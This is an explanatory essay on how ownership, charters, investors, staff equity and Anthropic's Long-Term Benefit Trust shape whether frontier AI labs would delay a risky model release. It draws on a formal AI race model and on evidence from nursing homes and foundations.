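Of the seven companies in the private placement, five sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and the other two make memory and chips for the industry. Amazon did not take part but already owned a large stake. When trading began, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

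Both companies rent computers to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee, and sell models that compete with Claude. Between January and September 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic told investors that the resulting conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

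The suppliers' shares carry no general vote, so any influence they have would most likely come through their contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, the two commitments come to about $75 million a day. If Anthropic stopped training a model because of a worrying test result, it would still have to pay for the idle computers.

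Some of the funding has also depended on the lab using the equipment. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached certain milestones. It paid $2.5 billion at the offering, and the rest still depends on milestones. Under terms like these, a lab that slows down may delay its own financing. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

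Chip makers generally gain when labs train larger models and serve more users. Google's interests are less clear. In the power-grid case, it would profit from a release because it owns shares in Anthropic and rents it computing power, but it might also profit from a delay because some customers would buy its Gemini models instead. Neither interest depends on whether the model is safe.

### Customers

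Selling to businesses gives a lab good reasons to build reliable products, but a bank has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that protect strangers from a blackout. Business customers also care about price, and Axios reported that by mid-2026 some were looking for cheaper models. A lab that spends heavily on precautions may therefore have trouble passing on the cost.

Governments can press AI developers to loosen restrictions on their models as well as tighten them. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that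 the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or look for other suppliers.

Anthropic's refusal lost it a very large customer, so it is better evidence that the company is willing to lose business than its pledge not to sell ads. It doesn't show that Anthropic would choose the limits the public would want, because a company could sincerely but wrongly believe that what is good for its mission is good for everyone. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and to challenge the government.

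### Staff

Labs pay staff much of their wages in shares and options. Before Anthropic's IPO, its employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, these were worth close to $250 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. One outside estimate is that up to 2,800 of them held more than $10 million each.

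If an engineer who runs the tests in the power-grid case holds $10 million in shares, and a delay would cut the share price by 10%, recommending a delay would cost her $1 million. She may well recommend the delay anyway, but she has a reason to hope that the worrying result was a mistake, and so do most of the colleagues who will check her work.

Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone with $10 million can afford to resign in protest, which is harder for someone with a mortgage and no savings. It is unclear which effect is stronger. But staff can overturn a board's decision if enough of them threaten to leave, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, so their financial interests matter even where they have no formal say.

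### The race to be first

All of these pressures are worse when rivals are close. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyses why, using a model in which *n* teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

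A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* stands for "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and none has a reason to cut safety.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.6, and *e* is 0.5. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.4, the weaker team can win only by going below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the weaker team could win with a safety level of nearly 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.4, its lead divided by *e*, without giving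 the weaker team a reason to overtake it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%.

If a third team with a capability of 0.7 joins, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though no team has become less conscientious.

The answer changes with what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *μ*/(*ne*). If each knows only its own, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). In every case safety cannot go above 1. With *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, these formulas give the following average chances that the winner's AI is safe:

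| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 100% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 44% | 28% |
| Every team's capability | 58% | 33% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in every row. The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it skips precautions, and stronger teams have to allow for that. Knowing everyone's capability is somewhat safer here than knowing only one's own, because a team with a clear lead can see that it has room to be careful. If capability counts for much more than skipping precautions (a large *μ*), the race is less dangerous in every case.

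The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, though Axios considers a winner-take-all AI market unlikely. The model also leaves out regulation, agreements between companies, and customers who will pay for reliability. It is still useful for comparing types of company, because it separates the number of rivals, which is the same for all of them, from how much each company minds losing. A lab with no other business and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has more to lose than Google if a rival gets ahead. A company with a sincere public purpose should mind less if a careful rival wins, because it mainly wants AI to go well. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

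### Whether a social purpose can survive profit

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, has argued that a company's social purpose tends to give way to the pursuit of profit. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws five lessons and a "dire warning" from that year's turmoil at OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete legal control, but Altman could have gone to Microsoft and taken key staff with him, leaving the board in control of a company without the people who made it valuable.

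In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a related process, which they called "amoral drift". Suppose a buyer offers shareholders $10 a share more than the current price and plans to recover the money by abandoning the company's safeguards. Each shareholder might be willing to give up $15 a share to keep the safeguards. But a small shareholder's decision will almost certainly not determine whether the sale goes through, so she sells for the extra $10. The others reason the same way, and the company changes hands even though most of its owners would have preferred to keep it as it was.

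Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to block a takeover of this kind. The drift would have to come from people the voting rules don't bind, such as engineers who can leave, suppliers who can withhold financing and customers who can switch. Developers have weakened their promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, which fits this account. OpenAI's crisis is weaker support. It shows that staff and investors can defeat a board, but the independent review found that the board had not dismissed Altman over safety, so the crisis doesn't show that they defeated it to put profit above safety.

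Tallarita concludes that good corporate governance can help for a while but is not "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, November 2026), he discusses what could make safety precautions last when they conflict sharply with profit.

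### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Labs reply that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei, describing his own company at its listing, said an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of it from the start. The labs' argument depends on several premises, some much easier to test than others.

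| Premise | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|
| Others would build comparable AI at about the same time without this lab | Partly, by measuring how quickly rivals match each new capability |
| The lab is more careful than whoever would take its place | Yes, by comparing companies' tests, safeguards and delays, if they disclose enough |
| Being at the frontier lets the lab make AI safer in ways it otherwise could not | Partly, by checking which safety methods needed frontier models and why rivals adopted them |
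| The lab does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit | Hardly, because nobody can observe the race without it |
| The lab will stay careful as the pressure grows | Yes, but only over time, as keeping its promises becomes expensive |

When several companies are similarly advanced, it is plausible that others would build powerful AI even if one of them stopped. But every company can make this argument, and each makes it truer by competing, so a lab that helped create a close race can't treat the race as something outside its influence.

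Influence over rivals is also difficult to establish. Anthropic has long hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its precautions. Other labs have adopted similar safety frameworks, but Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that regulators' pressure on all the labs could also explain this. Better evidence would be a precaution that rivals adopted soon after Anthropic did, when no law required it and no customer had asked for it.

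The race model raises a problem for the whole argument. In its five-team example, a team that always chose complete safety would never win if each team knew only its own capability. A careful lab can stay at the frontier only by accepting some of the risks its rivals accept. It may still do good by persuading them to slow down or helping governments write better rules, neither of which the model includes. But a lab could use "we must stay at the frontier" to justify dropping almost any precaution, one at a time. The argument would be more convincing if a lab said in advance what evidence would lead it to stop.

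The conclusion is also only comparative. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. If every developer would release the model in the power-grid case, people have little reason to rely on the one that would hesitate longest.

### Two poles

By December 2026 the companies are hard to sort into two types. OpenAI sells ads. Anthropic has public shareholders, and Alphabet, an advertising company, owns more than an eighth of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Alphabet has recorded an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake, so Alphabet, which owns Gemini, also profits when Claude does well. Google DeepMind was an independent research lab before Google bought it in 2014, and Meta is asking investors to help pay for its AI research.

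Advertising-funded platforms and research-focused labs are better understood as opposite ends of a range, and a company can move along it quickly, as OpenAI did in 2026.

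## Corporate purpose: what a charter obliges directors to do

A company whose business can change within a year needs something more lasting to keep it careful. One candidate is its charter, the founding document, filed with a state, that sets out the company's purpose. Directors have fiduciary duties, which legally require them to act loyally and carefully for someone else, and a company's legal form largely determines whom they act for. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, and the other three developers are ordinary corporations or parts of one.

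| | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom directors owe duties | The company and its shareholders | The company and its shareholders | The organisation and its charitable purpose |
| What they may do | Protect outsiders, if they can connect this to the company's long-term value | Protect outsiders even at shareholders' expense | Give up profit for the sake of the purpose |
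| What they must do | Pursue long-term value for shareholders, within the law | Balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit | Pursue the purpose and pay no profits to insiders |
| Who can sue if they don't | Shareholders | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | Mainly the state attorney general |

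### Ordinary corporations

A Meta shareholder tested the limits of the ordinary corporate form by suing the company's directors. He argued that most of Meta's investors own shares in many companies, so the directors should consider the damage Meta does to the wider economy. He cited news reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to worse body image among teenage girls, and that Meta had not acted because it needed young users. He also complained that the board had cited $5 billion in safety spending when Meta had spent $44 billion on share buybacks in 2021.

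In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), the judge dismissed a shareholder's suit even though he had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. He ruled that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, so harm to everyone else gave the shareholder no claim.

Directors who want to protect outsiders still have a lot of freedom. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) concludes that a board may choose to avoid harming outsiders but that shareholders cannot use fiduciary law to force it to.

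The one firm limit Laster identified is that directors may not knowingly break the law to increase profits. If a statute banned the release of certain models, the directors of any company would have to obey it. Beyond that, he called state corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities", meaning costs that fall on outsiders, because companies that disliked Delaware's rules could incorporate somewhere else.

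### Public benefit corporations

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Much of the statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, limits the effect of the directors' balancing duty. Directors do not owe this duty to the people the company affects or to those its public benefit is supposed to help. For example, someone who lost power in a blackout might sue the company for negligence, but could not sue its directors for striking the wrong balance.

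The statute also protects directors with a safe harbour. They satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not normally count as a conflict of interest for this purpose, so a director whose shares would lose $50 million if the company delayed a model could vote to release it and still be "disinterested". If directors without a conflict fail to balance interests as the statute requires, that failure is not disloyalty or bad faith, so a charter can excuse them from paying damages.

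Few people can sue. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a shareholder would need about 24,100 shares to reach the $2 million needed to sue. Most small investors own far less, but many Anthropic staff could qualify once they owned enough shares outright, and they are also the people most likely to know about a bad decision. The threshold is much higher at a large unlisted company such as OpenAI. At a $500 billion valuation, plaintiffs would need $10 billion of the company's shares, and investors on that scale would often be the ones who gained most from a release.

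A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring them. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company does not have to publish the report or have anyone outside check it. Several new frontier models can appear in a single autumn, so two years is a long time between reports.

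Thirteen years passed before a Delaware court issued a written ruling on the duties of PBC directors, and the shareholders' complaint in that case was financial. MPower Financing, a student lender, was short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors agreed to a deal that would raise two existing lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better offer.

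Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for shareholders, a rule from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that this cannot be the sole aim of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), who have other interests to balance (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The court then dismissed the claims under the safe harbour.

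This freedom is probably the most useful thing the form adds. If a buyer offers a high price because it plans to abandon a lab's safeguards, a PBC board can accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer, though it can also take the higher one. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, quote the court as calling the standard for PBC directors only "slightly different" from the ordinary one. They also note that the shareholders never challenged how the committee had balanced the other interests, so the ruling gives little idea of what balance would be unlawful. According to the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly traded or about to be, but case law on their directors' duties is still scarce.

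### Nonprofits

A nonprofit's directors must pursue its purpose. It has no shareholders, and it can make a profit but cannot distribute it to the people in charge. The state attorney general is the main outside enforcer of the directors' duty, because members of the public generally have no right to sue. When OpenAI planned to restructure, former employees and several charities therefore had to petition the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2025). Both attorneys general later reached agreements with OpenAI.

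An attorney general can act for people who own nothing in the organisation, which is an advantage over the PBC. But attorneys general have limited staff and may have aims of their own. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, cite a study of the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey on behalf of a school. The state stopped the trust from selling its Hershey shares, which according to the study made both shareholders and society worse off.

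### A $5 billion delay

Suppose the company in the power-grid case could delay its model for six months but would lose $5 billion in revenue. Its tests suggest a 3% chance that releasing the model now would lead to a major blackout. A blackout would cost the company $100 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and everyone else $400 billion. For simplicity, assume that the delay would remove the risk and cost nothing beyond the lost revenue.

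On average, an immediate release would cost shareholders 3% of $100 billion, or $3 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting. It would cost everyone together 3% of $500 billion, or $15 billion. Directors who count only shareholders' losses should delay when the chance of a blackout is above 5%, while those who count everyone's losses equally should delay when it is above 1%. A public purpose matters most when the chance is between 1% and 5%, because an immediate release then benefits shareholders on average but mainly puts other people at risk.

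If the directors of an ordinary corporation chose the delay, a shareholder could sue. The court would ask whether the directors had informed themselves, acted in good faith and been free of conflicts, and whether the delay had any rational business purpose. The directors could reply that 3% might be an underestimate, or that customers value caution, and would very probably win. Their defence would be weaker if their minutes recorded that the delay would leave shareholders worse off even in the long run. Directors may ordinarily consider other groups "only instrumentally", as a means of benefiting shareholders, according to the rule Greco and Guarnera quote.

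The directors of a PBC could safely write such a minute. The court would ask whether they were informed and disinterested, and whether a person of sound judgment could have approved the delay. A nonprofit's directors would not have to answer to shareholders for the $5 billion. If an attorney general challenged them, a court would ask whether they had honestly and carefully pursued the organisation's purpose. If that purpose was safe AI, they could easily defend a delay, unless losing the money would leave the organisation unable to pursue it.

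If the directors released the model immediately, the business judgment rule would protect them in an ordinary corporation. In a PBC, a shareholder with a large enough stake could argue that they had neglected the public, but directors who had studied and debated the tests would almost certainly fall within the safe harbour. An attorney general could argue that a nonprofit had betrayed its purpose. The directors could answer that staying at the frontier served that purpose, and courts tend to defer to nonprofit directors too. None of the three forms reliably requires directors to delay the release, though all of them allow it.

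The PBC rules have more force against directors who never looked at the evidence. The safe harbour protects informed decisions, so a board that released a model without seeing the test results might lose its protection. A board that made no decision at all would have an even weaker defence. That could matter at Anthropic, where Frazier has seen no explicit requirement that the board make release decisions.

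Lawsuits are also slow. The court ruled in July 2026 on money that MPower had needed in early 2025. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but someone with the right to sue would first have to learn that a dangerous release was coming.

### Contract failure

Outsiders might still be able to judge from a company's legal form whether to believe what it says. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist because of "contract failure", which happens when buyers cannot judge what they are getting. A patient in an emergency can't compare hospitals or tell whether the one she is in has enough nurses. If a for-profit hospital saves $1 million by hiring too few, its owners can keep the money. A nonprofit has to put it back into the organisation, so the people in charge gain less from cheating her, and she has more reason to trust them.

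Hwang and Lund think this is only part of the explanation. Nonprofit foundations control Carlsberg and IKEA, even though people can judge a beer or a bookcase for themselves. They suggest that a sincere purpose can partly replace supervision by shareholders, because it gives managers direction, motivates staff and encourages outsiders to hold the organisation to it. They oppose forcing a purpose on every company, because people believe in one only if it costs the organisation some profit.

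Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that contract failure helps to explain why donors use nonprofits but not why customers do. Someone who pays for famine relief in another country never sees whether the food arrives, whereas a customer at least receives something. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and calls it a mistake to compare only what their managers gain from cheating. Nonprofit managers also gain less from a good reputation, so they may have less to lose if caught.

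AI safety fits Hansmann's theory only in part. A bank can test whether a model writes good code, but it can't easily tell whether the developer tested properly for dangerous capabilities. In that respect it is like a patient who can't judge her care. Better information would solve the patient's problem, because she wants good care and would pay for it if she could recognise it. But it would not give the bank a reason to pay for strangers' safety.

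A ban on distributing profits could help with both problems, because it reduces what insiders gain from skimping, no matter who gets hurt. But PBCs have no such ban, and at OpenAI it applies only to the nonprofit parent. Staff and investors hold large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Under Hansmann's argument, then, PBC status gives people little reason to trust either company.

### Evidence from nursing homes and foundations

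Nursing homes are a good place to study the effects of ownership because there are thousands of them and their residents often can't judge the care or leave. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*. Ronald, McGregor and colleagues (2016) summarise the review's results in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*. Nonprofit homes scored about 11% higher on the quantity or quality of their staff and had about 9% fewer pressure ulcers. They also seemed to use physical restraints less and have fewer regulatory violations, but those differences could have been due to chance. Every statistically significant measure favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profits in three.

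Such comparisons can mislead if nonprofits attract healthier residents. Two later American studies, which Ronald and colleagues also describe, addressed this by using how close people lived to each type of home. People tend to choose a nearby home, so distance sorts them somewhat randomly between nonprofits and for-profits. Across almost 14,000 homes, both studies found more hospital admissions among residents of for-profit homes, and one also found worse mobility, pain and functioning. Changes of ownership are harder to interpret, because homes that became nonprofit generally improved after the change but had already been improving before it.

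*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) covers 205,079 people who entered Australian care homes, matching residents who had similar health and backgrounds. In cities, the risk of dying within a year was 13% higher in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones, and in the nearer regional areas it was 17% higher. Mortality didn't differ in remote areas, and emergency visits didn't differ anywhere. The results for government homes also don't fit a simple explanation based on profit. In the nearer regional areas, their residents had a 20% higher risk of death than those in nonprofit homes, but went to hospital less.

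Owners' incentives also vary among for-profit homes. Private-equity firms typically borrow heavily to buy companies and aim to sell them within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined records of 4.2 million short-stay patients at about 12,400 American for-profit homes, 1,674 of which such firms had acquired. In a simple before-and-after comparison with the other homes, acquisition raised deaths during the stay or the following 90 days by about 2%. But the acquired homes had also started taking healthier patients, and using distance to adjust for this raised the estimate to 11%. Nursing assistants spent 3% less time on each patient, and interest payments more than tripled.

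Other findings on private equity are mixed. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 acquired homes with 9,562 other for-profit homes and found that acquisition led to more emergency visits and hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can often manage. *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Braun, Yun and colleagues, 2020) found no significant difference in staffing, infections or deaths, although private-equity homes had less protective equipment.

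The Danish economist Steen Thomsen studies a structure closer to OpenAI's, in which a nonprofit foundation controls a business. Denmark has about 1,400 of these foundations. According to figures that Hwang and Lund cite, the foundations account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity, more than 70% of its stock market's value and about half of its research and development. Thomsen and Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies performed as well as investor-owned ones. A company can therefore do well without investors in control, but its financial performance is not evidence that it treats outsiders better.

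### What carries over to AI

The nursing-home studies make it plausible that owners who can take money out of a company will skimp on quality that others cannot see. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the skimping is worse when the owners want quick returns and the company has large debts, which is a reason to watch how urgently a lab needs money as well as its charter.

But the average differences between nonprofits and for-profits are mostly modest, and many for-profit nursing homes are better than many nonprofit ones. Comondore and colleagues warned that many factors may affect individual institutions. With only five developers to compare, such an average is weak evidence about any one of them.

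A nonprofit's behavior also depends on who else operates in its sector. Ronald and colleagues report that some nonprofit nursing homes put revenue ahead of quality where for-profit homes dominate, and that for-profit homes tend to be better where most homes are public or nonprofit. For-profit companies dominate frontier AI, so a nonprofit lab would probably face the same pressure to put revenue first.

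AI also differs from nursing care in ways that could make ownership matter more or less. Inspectors visit nursing homes, and researchers can count deaths across thousands of them. A catastrophic AI accident might happen only once, with no earlier accidents for inspectors or researchers to learn from, and it might harm people who never bought anything from the company. That makes the owners' motives more important. But AI developers, unlike nursing homes, are racing to make one another obsolete and need to raise tens of billions of dollars. A pure nonprofit cannot sell shares to raise such sums, and if it fell far behind, its good motives would have little effect on the most dangerous models.

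None of these studies examined PBCs. Unlike a nonprofit, a PBC can pay dividends and reward its managers with shares, so evidence in favour of nonprofits should not count in favour of Anthropic or OpenAI's for-profit company.

### Removing a purpose

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated aim was "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report, a stricter duty on paper than Delaware's.

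xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to the state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its own founding mission. The change attracted so little attention that Fortune still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation a year later.

xAI's benefit corporation status had required very little of it, so losing that status in May 2024 removed little protection and does not prove that the company became less careful. The episode is better evidence that a stated purpose is a weak restraint on whoever controls a company if the company can delete it without the public noticing.

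In 2017, Delaware still made certain public benefit corporation (PBC) amendments and mergers harder by setting special voting requirements, but the current statute has none. A PBC can now drop its status through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs approval from the board and a majority of the voting power, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

Companies can also write more specific restraints into their charters. Laster pointed out that Delaware law lets companies narrow their purpose, limit their directors' powers and tailor their directors' duties. A lab could prohibit itself from releasing any model until an outside body had confirmed that it passed certain tests. A court could enforce that rule more easily than a duty to balance competing interests, because it would only have to decide whether the confirmation existed. But the rule would protect the public only if someone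 with the right to sue was willing to do so, and only until people with enough votes to amend the charter removed it.

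## Independent control: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A charter restrains a company only while the people with power over its board want it to. At most companies those people are shareholders, who may lose money if the company holds back a profitable model. Under independent control, people with no financial stake in the company hold that power instead. Anthropic's version is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who own no shares and can elect four of the company's seven directors.

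Anthropic explained in 2023 that being a public benefit corporation was not enough on its own, because directors would still be accountable only to stockholders. Under the trust, people who gain nothing from a model release choose most of the directors. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

The trust gained its power in stages. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, revised it over the next two years, and then gave the trustees the right to elect a growing number of directors, with a majority due by 2027. According to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

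### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before its listing, divides power among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
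| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, an article in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), points out that the two shares carry separate powers rather than percentages of the same vote. The founders' share is enough to decide shareholder resolutions and elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but it gives the founders no say over the other four seats.

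*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the rules for the founders' share. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

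The founders' share does not provide independent control, because they have a great deal of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, while a trustee would lose nothing. Each founder would still lose about $400 million counting only the fifth of their equity that they have not pledged to give away.

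The trust gives Anthropic's charter some protection that xAI's lacked. Anthropic would need its board's approval to give up its PBC status. If all seven seats were full, the three directors the founders elect would have to persuade at least one director the trust had chosen.

Because the trust, an outside body, can elect most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some requirements, including the one for an independent nominating and governance committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is the company's president and co-founder, and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

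### The trustees

At the end of October, four people held the trust's five positions:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. According to Anthropic's announcement of an earlier appointment, trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones in consultation with the company. Only Shah remains from the original five, so other trustees elected most of the current ones. The company's role is still a weakness, because a body that exists to oppose management should not need management's approval of its members. Consultation does not give the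 company a veto, but trustees may hesitate to pick someone it dislikes.

A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic later has a financial interest in staying on good terms with it, even without owning shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, governments often impose a waiting period on officials who want to join companies they have regulated, and a similar rule would make the trustees' independence more credible.

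Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. None of the four current trustees comes from that field. The directors the trust has chosen, including Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, are mostly known for running companies.

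A board has to stand up to a successful chief executive, and someone who has run a large company may do this better than a researcher who has never sat on a board. Narasimhan also comes from an industry where companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But if the staff who tested a model disagree about what the results mean, directors without technical knowledge will have trouble telling who is right and may defer to the chief executive.

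### If the trustees object to a release

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release the model in the power-grid case and the trustees object. The trustees would probably know about the tests, because Anthropic sends them its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release. They would first tell him and the board why they disagree, since advising both is part of their role.

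Published accounts conflict on whether the trustees could then stop the release themselves. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. An earlier article, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026), described electing most directors as the trust's one major formal power.

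The prospectus, which became public four days after the *Bilanz* article, supports the narrower account. The trust's share carries no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. According to Popular AI, the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Under the charter in force before the listing, the company had to warn the trust before taking certain drastic steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The warning gave the trustees time to act through the board but no power to veto the step themselves.

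The trustees would therefore need the directors to stop the release. The question might not reach the board, since Frazier found no explicit requirement that it make release decisions. If the board did vote, the three directors elected by the founders, including the chief executive, might well support him. All four of the trust's directors would then have to vote against him. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all four would is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 90% each, it is 66%. Real directors talk to one another, so all four would be more likely than this calculation assumes to vote the same way, whether for or against him.

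Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had appointed to the board, left in May 2026. His departure left the trust's appointees with three of six seats, ending its long-promised majority after little more than a month. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. In this dispute, a three-to-three split would have let him approve his own proposal.

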